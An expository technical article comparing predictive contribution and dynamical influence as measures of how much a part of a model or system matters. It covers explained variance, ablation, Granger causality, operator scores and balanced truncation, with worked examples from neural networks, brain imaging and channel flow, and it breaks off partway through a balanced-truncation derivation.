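# Predictive contribution and dynamical influence of features and components in learned models

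## Two ways to measure how much a part of a system matters

Predictive contribution and dynamical influence are two scores for how much one part of a system matters. The system can be a neural network, a simulated fluid or a statistical model fitted to economic records. The part can be a variable, a weight, a group of neurons or a direction in the space of possible states. Predictive contribution is how much the part improves prediction on average over a data distribution. Dynamical influence is how much a change imposed on the part alters the system's later states or outputs over a stated horizon.

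The choice of score matters because engineers delete low-scoring parts to make a model smaller, and researchers who want to understand a network usually start from the high-scoring ones. Predictive contribution is easier to measure because it can be computed from recorded data, without interfering with the system. It is often a fair guide to influence, but a part that contributes very little to average prediction can still determine what the system does next.

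In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) distinguished two measures of how much one variable matters to another. Information transfer is how much knowing the first variable's state helps predict the second's next state. Causal effect is how much that next state would change if somebody changed the first variable. Information transfer can be measured by observation alone, but measuring causal effect requires an intervention, or enough knowledge of the system's rules to work out what an intervention would do.

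### Explained variance

The most common measure of predictive contribution is explained variance. Let $x$ be the quantity to predict, $\hat{x}$ the prediction and $\bar{x}$ the mean of $x$ over the data. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

and explained variance is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect prediction, and an FVU of 1 means that the model does no better than someone who always guesses the mean. Values above 1 are possible, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, when the errors exceed the spread of the data. To score a single part, one computes the explained variance with the part and without it and takes the difference.

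The formula divides one average by another. Some software has instead computed the ratio for every data point and then averaged the ratios, which can give a very different number. For example, a dataset with nine values of −1 and one of 9 has a mean of 0. Suppose a model predicts the 9 exactly and predicts −0.5 for each of the others. The squared errors sum to 2.25 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 90, so the explained variance is 97.5%. The ratio for each individual point is 0.25 for the nine values and 0 for the tenth, so averaging the ratios gives 0.225 and an explained variance of 77.5%.

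Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, mixed two ways of calculating explained variance when he compared a plain clustering method with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another model's activations (its internal values on a given input) from a few active features. His own figures were ratios of averages, while the published figures he compared them with were averages of ratios. He also forgot to subtract the mean. With these errors, clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 features active at once matched it. After he corrected them, clustering explained 72–87%, about the same as basic autoencoders and less than the better ones. The two calculations gave roughly proportional results on his data, so either works for ranking similar models if used consistently.

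A subtler problem is that squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of several language models a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is that direction's share, the total splits as

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

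An autoencoder that reconstructs the dominant direction accurately can therefore reconstruct everything else badly and still score almost as high. On the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, one such autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Ablation

The usual way to test a component inside a working network is ablation, which means removing the component, running the network on many inputs, and recording how much the average loss rises. The result depends on what replaces the component's output, because later layers still need a value there. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average value, and resample ablation with its value on another, randomly drawn input. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a component's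 neutral state to be zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explained why the choice of replacement value matters so much. Replacing a component's value deletes what it carried about the present input, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To keep it small, they search for the constant that raises the loss least, and they prove that no other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss. This is because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.

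They tested the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, replacement with the best constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, about nine tenths of the increase in loss under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement. An ablation effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the replacement value is reported with it. Even the best constant may carry some false information, and it has to be found by gradient descent separately for each task.

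Ablation is an intervention that can measure either predictive contribution or influence, depending on how we analyze the results. Averaging the resulting loss over a data distribution gives a predictive contribution, which has the weaknesses of any average. Examining the effect on one input at a time, or following it through the system's later outputs, measures influence.

### Influence as a derivative and as an intervention

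The simplest setting for influence is a linear system, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present one plus noise, $x_{k+1} = A x_k + \epsilon_k$. Suppose that someone nudges variable $j$ at time 0. The resulting change in variable $i$ after $k$ steps, per unit of nudge, is

$$\frac{\partial x_{i,k}}{\partial x_{j,0}} = [A^k]_{ij}.$$

Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, base their analysis on this matrix power, the propagator, which maps a small change now to the resulting change later. The propagator does not include the variance of variable $j$ or its correlations with other variables.

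In a nonlinear system the matrix changes from state to state, and the propagator becomes a product of local derivative matrices (Jacobians), one for each step along the path that the system follows. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability*, turn the product into one score per variable. They nudge variable $j$, follow the response for $T$ steps, and add up its squared size:

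$$E_j = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \|\Phi^{\tau} e_j\|^2,$$

where $\Phi^{\tau}$ is the propagator over $\tau$ steps and $e_j$ the unit nudge. The score depends on the state from which it starts. In a six-variable test system with connections that saturate, a hub held 46% of the total influence near the origin and 15% after its connections had saturated. It depends on units too. Rescaling the variables while leaving the dynamics alone could move one variable's share from a small minority to a large majority, so Kuskova and colleagues first put every variable on a common scale.

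The definition includes the horizon, and a part can have no effect at one horizon and be important at another. Cattafesta and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of eight cells along which a flow carries disturbances. At each step, a cell keeps 0.8 of its own value and receives 0.2 of its upstream neighbour's. A nudge to the first cell takes three steps to reach the fourth, so a one-step test would measure zero influence of the first cell on the fourth. The effect peaks at steps 14 and 15, about when the flow has covered the distance, and then fades.

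A measure of influence must also specify what is being influenced. Often only some function of the later state matters, such as the rate at which a fluid dissipates energy or the probability that a chatbot gives a harmful answer. The relevant derivative is then the derivative of this quantity of interest with respect to the present state. A change in one direction can alter the later state a great deal without affecting the quantity of interest, while a change in another can strongly affect that quantity but barely alter the state as a whole. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues, 2026) computes such sensitivities by backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients when training neural networks. One backward pass gives the sensitivity to every present variable, which makes the calculation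 practical in systems with very many variables.

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but real interventions have a finite size. If $F$ is the output, $H$ the present activation and $\Delta$ the edit, the effect is $F(H+\Delta)-F(H)$, and the derivative gives only its first-order part, $\Delta^{\top}\nabla F(H)$. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this approximation by pushing language-model activations along chosen feature directions. For small pushes, it was nearly exact. For pushes scaled to the feature's largest activation, it still had the right sign almost every time. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

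Thresholds are a worse problem for derivatives. If a mechanism does nothing until an input passes some level and then acts at full strength, its derivative is zero on both sides of that level, and only an intervention large enough to cross it will reveal the mechanism. Derivatives take little enough compute to calculate for every part of a large model, so a sensible routine is to screen with them and then confirm with interventions of realistic size. The screening will still miss threshold mechanisms that were off when the derivatives were calculated.

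### A rare switch

Suppose that a system produces the output

$$y = u + 10s,$$

where $u$ is ordinary bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ is a switch, independent of $u$, that equals 1 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0. The switch term has variance $100 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999$, or almost exactly 0.01. The total variance is about 1.01, so the switch supplies about 1% of it. A model that contains $u$ and leaves out the switch explains 99% of the variance, and few people would object to it on that evidence.

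The switch contributes only 1% of the variance but is responsible for practically every output above 6. Noise alone exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. The switch is on once in ten thousand draws, and the output then exceeds 6 unless $u$ falls below −4, which is very unlikely. Only about one in 100,000 of the outputs above 6 therefore occurs with the switch off, so someone who needed to prevent large outputs could ignore $u$.

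The mismatch follows from the form of an average. Take any part that adds an amount $c$ to the output on the inputs where it is active and nothing elsewhere, and let $p$ be its firing frequency, the share of inputs on which it is active. If one sets it to zero, the output changes only on the active inputs, and the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[c^2] = p \times \mathbb{E}[c^2 \mid \text{active}].$$

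The score is the part's firing frequency times the square of its conditional effect, which is the size of its effect on the inputs where it is active. For the switch, this gives $0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01$. Mean ablation gives 0.009999, which is practically the same. Resampling gives 0.02, because it also turns the switch on by mistake about as often as it turns it off.

A part that is always active and adds either +0.1 or −0.1 at random has a score of $1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$, the same as the switch. Removing this part never moves the output by more than 0.1, while removing the switch does nothing 9,999 times in 10,000 and then moves the output by 10. Someone who has only the two average scores cannot tell which part is which. The averages become less helpful as the active cases get rarer. A part that fires once in a million inputs would need an effect of 100 to reach the same score.

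The same holds for any loss, not just squared error. When a part is already zero on most inputs, zero ablation raises the average loss by the part's firing frequency times the average rise on the inputs where it is active. A similar product appears in training. According to *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), when features seldom occur together, the loss that trains a sparse autoencoder weights the error on each feature by the probability that it fires alone times its mean squared activation when active. A rare feature therefore gets little weight in both training and evaluation.

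*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes an error that averages over features instead of inputs, so that each feature counts equally however rarely it fires. Computing this error requires the true features, which are known in an artificial test problem but not in a real language model. A more modest remedy is to report how often a feature fires and its conditional effect as two separate numbers. Another option is to score the tail directly, for instance by expected shortfall, which is the average over a stated worst fraction of cases. Over the largest 0.01% of outputs, this average is about 4 without the switch and about 10 with it.

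### A growing direction

The same kind of mismatch can develop over time without any rare event. Suppose a system's states have a total variance of 1, and one direction accounts for 0.0001 of it. The amplitude along this direction grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the variance in all other directions stays constant. Variance is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the variance along this direction grows by a factor of 2.25 at each step.

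| Steps ahead | Growth in amplitude | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 26 | 0.066 |
| 12 | 130 | 1.7 |

After 12 steps, the direction alone has about 1.7 times the variance that the entire system had at the start. A reduced model that left it out would explain 99.99% of the variance at step 0, but its forecasts for step 12 would miss about 63% of the variance then (1.7 out of 2.7), even if it predicted every other direction perfectly.

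The middle column is the derivative discussed earlier, the propagator along this one direction. It does not depend on how much variance the direction holds now. Conversely, a direction that holds 90% of the present variance but whose amplitude halves at each step will have almost none left after 12 steps, so a forecaster interested in step 12 could drop it.

Exponential growth of this sort cannot continue for long in a real system, since some nonlinearity eventually limits it. A record long enough to cover the later steps would include the large variance, but the average score would then reflect the importance of the original direction only if the growth stayed in that direction. If a small disturbance in one direction causes a large one in another, the large variance is in the second direction, and the first looks negligible even in the long record.

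### Where the two scores disagree

Predictive contribution and influence can differ because of rarity, as in the switch example, growth over time, as in the other example, or correlation between parts. If two variables move together, a model that already has one gains little from the other, even if the other drives the outcome. Cattafesta and colleagues derive that, in a two-variable linear system, Granger causality, a standard measure of how much one series improves the forecast of another, equals the influence of the source multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables. At a correlation of 0.9, Granger causality is 19% of the influence.

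Such disagreement also occurs in models fitted to real data. Kuskova and colleagues trained a neural forecasting model on sixteen indicators of democracy for 89 countries and computed the influence score $E_j$ of each indicator over eight steps. An indicator's influence was almost unrelated to how much it varied within countries (a rank correlation of 0.03). The indicator for elected officials varied the most but typically ranked fourteenth in influence. Freedom of association and freedom of expression were the two most influential indicators in nearly all of twenty retrained versions of the model, but the order of the ten or so indicators in the middle of the ranking changed considerably between training runs. These results concern influence within the fitted model, since nobody has intervened on the countries themselves.

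Conversely, a part can predict well and influence nothing. In a very simple example from Guo and colleagues, a network stores the same number $X$ in two places, and its output depends only on the second. A linear probe (a regression fitted to the stored values) on the first place predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but changing the value there has zero effect on the output. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) explains that a hidden common cause can produce the same mismatch in recorded data. If an unobserved variable drives two others, one of them may help forecast the other, even though intervening on it would leave the other unchanged.

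Lizier and Prokopenko found both kinds of disagreement in a single system, a row of on-off cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. In large regions of the row, the cells repeat a four-step cycle. A cell's own past there predicts its future almost completely and a neighbour's state adds next to nothing, yet flipping the neighbour would change the cell's next state. Cells two places away cannot affect a cell within one step, but they still helped to predict its next state because they were correlated with the cell in between. Their apparent contribution followed a pattern much like that of the adjacent cells, but fell to zero once Lizier and Prokopenko accounted for the cells in between.

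## Two coupled variables: a driver that adds little to prediction

The smallest system in which predictive contribution and influence can be compared exactly has two variables, one of which drives the other:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + c y_k + \epsilon_{x,k}, \qquad y_{k+1} = b y_k + \epsilon_{y,k}.$$

At every step, each variable keeps part of its previous value and receives fresh noise. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ set how much each variable keeps, and both lie between −1 and 1, so old values fade. The coefficient $c$ is the only link between the variables, and it lets $y$ affect $x$ but not the reverse.

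With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.9$, $c = 0.4$ and noise of variance 1 in both equations, the variance of $y$ is $1/(1-0.9^2) = 5.26$ and that of $x$ is 4.29. Holding $y$ at zero permanently would reduce the variance of $x$ to $1/(1-0.5^2) = 1.33$. So about 69% of the variance of $x$ is due to $y$, but leaving $y$ out of a forecasting model reduces its accuracy by much less than that.

### Granger causality and the refitted model

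Granger causality compares two forecasts of the next value of $x$. The full model uses the present values of $x$ and $y$, and the restricted model uses $x$ alone. The score is the relative rise in the variance of the one-step error when $y$ is dropped:

$$F^{GC} = \frac{\tilde\sigma^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of the full model and $\tilde\sigma^2$ that of the restricted one. In the example the full model misses only the fresh noise, so its error variance is 1. The restricted model has an error variance of 1.40, which gives a Granger score of 0.40. In terms of explained variance, the full model explains 76.7% of the variance in the next value of $x$, and the restricted model still explains 67.4%.

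The restricted model performs this well because the forecaster refits it without $y$, and least squares then raises the coefficient on $x$ from 0.5 to 0.82. Since $y$ changes slowly and has been driving $x$ for many steps, a high $x$ usually means a high $y$. The larger coefficient therefore includes part of the effect of $y$, which looks like persistence of $x$ itself.

### The correlation penalty

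Cattafesta and colleagues compare the Granger score with what they call an operator score, which they build from the propagator. For one step of this system it is

$$F^{op} = \frac{c^2\,\mathrm{var}(y)}{\sigma^2} = 0.16 \times 5.26 = 0.84.$$

It measures how large the response of $x$ is, relative to the noise in $x$, when $y$ fluctuates by a typical amount.

To get from one score to the other, split $y$ into the part that $x$ predicts and a remainder:

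$$y_k = \beta x_k + r_k, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}.$$

The remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with $x$ and has variance $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{var}(y)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables. Putting this into the equation for $x$ gives

$$x_{k+1} = (a + c\beta)\,x_k + c\,r_k + \epsilon_{x,k}.$$

The bracket is the refitted coefficient, $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.82$. What the restricted model misses is $c\,r_k + \epsilon_{x,k}$, with variance $\sigma^2 + c^2(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{var}(y)$. Subtracting $\sigma^2$ and dividing by it leaves the relation quoted in the previous section:

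$$F^{GC} = F^{op}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.525, so the Granger score is $0.842 \times 0.475 = 0.400$. Cattafesta and colleagues call $\rho^2$ the correlation penalty, since it is the fraction of the source's operator score that is missing from its Granger score.

The operator score does not contain $a$, but the Granger score depends on it through the correlation. If $a$ changes from 0.5 to −0.9, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.04 and the Granger score doubles to 0.81, although the effect of $y$ on $x$ is unchanged. A difference in Granger scores between two systems, or in one system before and after an event, may therefore come from a difference in how the receiver depends on its own past.

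Standard Granger tests let both models use the whole past, not just the latest values. This system's next state depends only on its present state, so the extra history can help only the restricted model, which can only lower the score. Here the score falls slightly, from 0.400 to 0.385.

Transfer entropy, the information-theoretic relative of Granger causality, measures how much knowing $y$ reduces uncertainty about the next value of $x$, given the past of $x$. For Gaussian variables it equals $\tfrac12\log_2(1+F^{GC})$, so the same penalty applies. In the example it is 0.24 bits, and replacing $F^{GC}$ with the operator score would give 0.44.

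*Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (Sun and Bollt, 2015) simulates two chaotic oscillators, one driving the other. Transfer entropy from the driver was positive while the coupling was weak, but dropped to zero once the coupling strength passed 0.5 and the oscillators synchronised. The driver was acting more strongly than before, but the two series were identical, so the driver's past added nothing to a prediction made from the driven oscillator's own past.

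The same problem occurs in ordinary regression, which doesn't involve time. A popular importance score, LOCO (leave out covariates), is the rise in error when a model is refitted without one variable. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, called the effect of correlation between variables on this score "correlation bias". They proposed a corrected score that estimates what LOCO would be if the variable were independent of the others.

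Another option is to shuffle the variable's values without refitting the model and measure how much the error rises. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds that correlation does not affect this score, because no other variable can take over the missing effect unless the model is refitted. In the two-variable example, shuffling $y$ raises the error variance by 1.68, twice the operator score, whatever the correlation.

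*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether to remove the effect of correlation depends on what importance is supposed to capture. The Granger score suits someone deciding whether to pay for a sensor on $y$ when there is already one on $x$, but someone who intends to change $y$ needs the operator score. Dividing the Granger score by $1-\rho^2$ recovers the operator score in principle, but it also magnifies any error in the estimated correlation, by a factor of 100 when $\rho^2$ is 0.99. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that with perfect correlation, the data do not identify the variable's importance.

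### More variables, larger gaps

With many variables, the penalty for a single source becomes the $R^2$ of a regression of that source on every variable that the restricted model retains. For a group of sources $s$ acting on a group of receivers $r$, with retained variables $z$ (the receivers and everything else), Cattafesta and colleagues obtain

$$F^{op} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A_{rs}\Sigma_s A_{rs}^{\top})}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\epsilon_r})}, \qquad F^{GC} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A_{rs}\Sigma_{s|z} A_{rs}^{\top})}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\epsilon_r})}.$$

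Here $A_{rs}$ is the part of the propagator that maps the sources to the receivers, $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of the sources, $\Sigma_{s|z}$ is their remaining covariance after the best linear prediction from $z$, and $\Sigma_{\epsilon_r}$ is the covariance of the noise. The formulas differ only in which source covariance they use. Adding a variable to $z$ can only improve the prediction of the sources, so it can only shrink $\Sigma_{s|z}$ and widen the gap between the formulas' values.

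The proof holds only if both scores use the same matrix $A$, fitted with all relevant variables. If some of these variables were not recorded, the fitted coefficients absorb their effects, and a Granger score may be higher or lower than the operator score.

The eight-cell chain from the previous section gives a physical example. Cattafesta and colleagues derived it from the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid that carries disturbances along and smooths them out. They made the noise in the first cell ten times as large as in the others, so the downstream cells held delayed copies of the first cell's behavior. At the horizon where the first cell's effect on the fourth cell is largest, the Granger score was 36.6% below the operator score. Lengthening the chain from six to 24 cells made no visible difference, because most of the overlap was with the two cells next to the source.

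The gap was larger in brain imaging. Cattafesta and colleagues fitted a linear model to resting-state scans of ten people, covering 80 brain regions in eight networks, and scored all 56 directed pairs of networks. The Granger score was on average 39.4% below the operator score when conditioned only on the receiving network. Conditioning on all other regions as well raised the gap to 73.0%. Activity in many regions of a resting brain rises and falls together, so little variation is unique to any one network. The pattern of strong and weak links stayed much the same, so the gap matters less to a researcher who only ranks links than to one who interprets their size.

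Nonlinearity does not seem to drive the gap. Cattafesta and colleagues simulated sound waves ranging from very gentle to strong enough to form shocks, and fitted a linear model to readings from a row of eight probes. As the waves grew stronger, the fitted matrix moved steadily away from its linear reference, but the penalty fell from 47% to 1% and then rose to 54%. It was lowest where the wave front had become so thin that small random shifts in its position changed each probe's reading almost independently. In the strongest waves, a long, smooth slope followed the front, and the probes' readings varied together again.

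### Limits of the operator score

The operator score still includes the variance of the source. If the noise in $y$ had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the score would fall from 0.84 to 0.0084, though a unit change in $y$ would still move $x$ by 0.4. A strong driver that rarely changes, like the rare switch in the previous section, therefore gets a low score on both measures. Only the bare propagator entry, here $c$, does not depend on the source's variance.

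Srivastava, Jiménez-Fernández and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Operator theoretic causality analysis of fluid flows using linearized dynamics*. They started from the bare entry and added the variance to bring the score closer to classical statistics. They also showed how the bare entry can mislead. In one example, a first variable lowers a third directly and raises it through a second. The net effect after time $t$ is $t^2/2 - t$, which is zero at $t = 2$ although both pathways are active. To catch such cases, they computed a bound from the absolute values of the coefficients, so the pathways cannot cancel. A zero in that bound guarantees no influence at any horizon.

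The operator score is also sensitive to measurement error. In the sound-wave test, sensor noise at 5% of the signal changed the fitted matrix by less than 1% but cut the operator score from 124 to 69, because it inflated the error variance in the score's denominator. At 30% noise, the score was 3.9. Subtracting the known noise from the estimates largely restored the score, though with wide uncertainty at the highest noise level. The penalty changed much less because it is a ratio in which the error variance cancels.

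A more basic limit is that the identity between the two scores is a property of the fitted linear model. It follows from the algebra of least squares, so it holds for any dataset, including data from a nonlinear system. In the sound-wave test it held to machine precision at every amplitude, even where the fitted matrix differed from its linear reference by 59%. The identity is therefore no evidence that the fitted matrix describes real causes. A hidden common cause could make the fitted $c$ positive where no influence exists. The 73% in the brain data is a gap between two numbers calculated from one fitted model, and nobody stimulated the regions to test which links were real.

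### Variables that predict without driving

So far the predictive score has been too low for a real driver. It can also be too high for a variable that drives nothing, like the cells two places away in the row that Lizier and Prokopenko studied. When they applied an interventional measure to those cells, it correctly gave zero. They had to use their knowledge of the rules to calculate this, because some of the necessary combinations of states never occurred in a recording of the row.

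Sun and Bollt found that transfer entropy identified false drivers in networks of three oscillators. In one network, $X$ received input from $Y$, and $Z$ had no path to $X$, yet transfer entropy from $Z$ to $X$ was positive. The coupling was so strong that each oscillator's next state depended mainly on its neighbours, so $Z$ held information about an earlier state of $X$. That earlier state had also influenced $Y$, which then determined the next state of $X$. Sun and Bollt's remedy, causation entropy, measures how much information $Z$ adds about the next state of $X$ when the current states of both $X$ and $Y$ are already known. It was close to zero.

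Conditioning on more variables removes false drivers, but by Cattafesta and colleagues' argument it also lowers the scores of true ones. A variable with a low conditional score could have no influence, or it could be a strong driver that moves together with the other variables. It may not be possible to tell which from recorded data alone.

The amount of history matters in the same way. For influence from the adjacent cell, Lizier and Prokopenko's interventional measure averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, conditioned on the other neighbour and one past state of the receiving cell, gave nearly the same value, 0.521 bits. With 16 past states it fell to 0.193 bits, because the receiving cell's longer history already revealed most of what the neighbour would do. One past state was the right amount because a cell's current state is the only part of its own history that directly affects its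 next state, but someone who had only the recording would not know that. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend establishing the causal sources, by intervention where possible, before measuring how much information each one transfers.

### Emergent contribution: influence in fitted nonlinear models

The analysis so far assumes one fixed matrix, but many fitted models are nonlinear. Kuskova and colleagues designed the score $E_j$ from the previous section for such models and named it emergent contribution. It is the summed squared response to a nudge, including the nudge itself. The calculation needs only local derivatives, so it works for any differentiable model.

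If the model is linear and does not change over time, the score equals average controllability, a standard control-theory measure of how strongly a push to one variable spreads. In the two-variable example, with both variables scaled to unit variance and a horizon of eight steps, the score is 6.7 for $y$ and 1.3 for $x$. About 4.3 of the 6.7 comes from $y$'s own persistence and 2.4 from its effect on $x$, so a high score does not necessarily mean a large effect on other variables.

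The scaling also makes the measure depend on the source's variance again. After scaling, a unit nudge is one standard deviation of the variable, so a driver that varies little gets a small nudge in its original units, much as in the operator score.

Kuskova and colleagues tested emergent contribution on simulated systems with known equations, where they could find each variable's true influence by nudging it and running the real dynamics. They compared how well emergent contribution and average controllability, calculated from a single linear approximation, ranked the variables. The table gives emergent contribution's rank correlation with the true influence minus that of average controllability, so positive values favour emergent contribution.

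| Change in the dynamics over time | Weak nonlinearity | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Smooth drift | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lasting switches of the main driver | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Lasting reversals of a driver's sign | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The large gains came when a variable pushed the others up for a while and then pushed them down. A single linear approximation blends the two periods, so their effects cancel and the variable looks weak. Emergent contribution follows the system through each period and adds up squared responses, which cannot cancel. Nonlinearity by itself made little difference, and neither did gradual change.

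Emergent contribution still relies on derivatives, which limits its accuracy when nudges are very large. With weak nonlinearity and the largest nudges, its rank correlation with the truth was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for average controllability.

Emergent contribution offered modest gains on real data. Kuskova and colleagues fitted the same type of neural model to five datasets, on democracy, economic development, macroeconomics and finance, stock-market volatility, and air quality. They compared emergent contribution with a simpler calculation, a stronger version of average controllability that averages the local derivative matrices along the path. The rankings were almost the same, so the simpler calculation would have been enough for most of these datasets. One minus the rank correlation was 0.09 for the macroeconomic and financial data, 0.04 for democracy, and 0.01 or 0.02 for the other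 three. Nobody knows the true influences in these systems, so we can't tell from the remaining differences which ranking is better.

A variable with a high score could be a component that the rest of the system relies on, an amplifier that spreads shocks, or a relay that mostly passes on what other variables do. The score does not distinguish between these roles, although one would want to protect a component the system relies on and dampen an amplifier. Kuskova and colleagues do not claim that a high score makes a variable important or valuable.

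## Low-energy patterns in channel flow, and the compression of state-space models

Since 1981, control engineers have had a method that accounts for both how often a system receives a nudge, which emergent contribution omits, and what a movement leads to, which explained variance does not measure. They now use it on simulated fluids, and machine-learning researchers use it to shrink state-space models, a family of neural networks.

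### Ranking patterns by energy

A simulated flow can have more than 100,000 variables, which is too many for a controller that has to react in real time. Engineers therefore describe the flow by a few modes, which are fixed patterns whose amplitudes vary in time. They usually choose these modes by proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which is principal component analysis applied to snapshots of the flow. The snapshots form the columns of a matrix $X$, and the modes are the leading eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$. The first mode has the largest share of the average kinetic energy, the second has the largest share of what remains, and so on. No set of $r$ patterns reproduces the snapshots with a smaller mean squared error than the first $r$ modes.

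POD ranks patterns by energy, which is a sum of squares like variance, so it ranks them by explained variance. To build a forecasting model, one writes the state as a sum of the first $r$ patterns, $x(t) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_j(t)\,\theta_j$, and projects the equations of motion onto them. This gives $r$ equations for the amplitudes $a_j$, which omit any effect that passes through a discarded pattern.

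### Growth that the energetic modes miss

Ilak and Rowley tested this ranking on flow between two parallel walls in *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2008). They simulated disturbances to a smooth flow that were small enough for linear equations to be accurate. The simulation had 133,120 variables and a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects) of 2000. At this Reynolds number, all small disturbances eventually die out, but their energy can first grow a great deal. They gave the fluid a brief local push in the middle of the channel. The disturbance soon turned into long streaks of fast and slow fluid, and its energy peaked about 160 time units after the push.

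The first five POD modes held 99.72% of the energy in the recorded response, but a model built on them did not reproduce the growth. Adding modes six to nine made practically no difference. Adding the tenth mode, which held 0.025% of the energy, improved the model significantly, and a model with only modes 1, 2, 3 and 10 did as well as one with the first ten. The next improvement came from mode 17, which held 0.0074% of the energy. Modes 10 and 17 did not stand out in the energy ranking, and Ilak and Rowley found them by trying different combinations and looking at the shapes of the patterns.

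Ilak and Rowley then built models by balanced truncation, which combines excitation and influence. A model with three balanced modes followed the energy curve closely except for a short initial period. Ordinary POD needed about 30 modes to match the accuracy of the balanced models. When they raised the Reynolds number to 3000 while keeping the old modes, the model with the first 17 POD modes became unstable. The model with modes 1, 2, 3, 10 and 17 remained stable but was highly inaccurate. The three-mode balanced model was still close to the full simulation.

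Three modes were enough because the quantity of interest was the total energy. The travelling waves in this flow hold little energy, but they cause two resonant peaks in the response to a force that oscillates at about 1 radian per time unit. A balanced model needed six modes to reproduce the larger peak and ten to reproduce both. A POD model needed all of the first 17 and still showed false peaks.

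### How a weak pattern feeds a strong one

Fluid moves faster in the middle of a channel than near the walls. A weak vortex whose axis points along the channel carries slow fluid towards the middle and fast fluid towards the wall. This takes little energy, but the displaced fluid forms strong streaks, which draw their energy from the main flow. Fluid dynamicists call this the lift-up effect. The vortices hold little energy, so POD ranks them low, even though the streaks would not form without them.

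A system with two variables is enough to show the mathematics. Let $s$ be the strength of a streak, $v$ that of a vortex, and $w$ an outside force:

$$s_{k+1} = 0.9\,s_k + 5\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = 0.5\,v_k + w_k.$$

Each variable decays on its own. But if a push sets $v$ to 1 while $s$ is 0, $s$ rises to 5, 7 and then 7.55 over the next three steps before declining.

The matrix of this system has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, so a state along either eigenvector shrinks at every step. A combination of the two can still grow for a while because the eigenvectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.08)$, point in almost the same direction. The starting state $(0, 1)$ equals 12.5 times the first minus 12.5 times the second, and these two large terms nearly cancel. The second term shrinks faster, so they stop cancelling and the streak appears, with $s_k = 12.5\,(0.9^k - 0.5^k)$. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not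 perpendicular are called non-normal, and the equations for disturbances in a shear flow are strongly non-normal.

If $w$ is random noise with variance 1, the variance of $s$ settles at 462.5 and that of $v$ at 1.33. The first POD mode consists almost entirely of the streak and accounts for 99.7% of the total variance.

### Balanced truncation step by step

Balanced truncation applies to any stable linear system with inputs $w$ and outputs $y$:

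$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

In the example the output is the streak, so $y = s$.

The first step is to compute the controllability Gramian, which measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction:

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} A^i B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^i = \begin{pmatrix} 462.5 & 6.1 \\ 6.1 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

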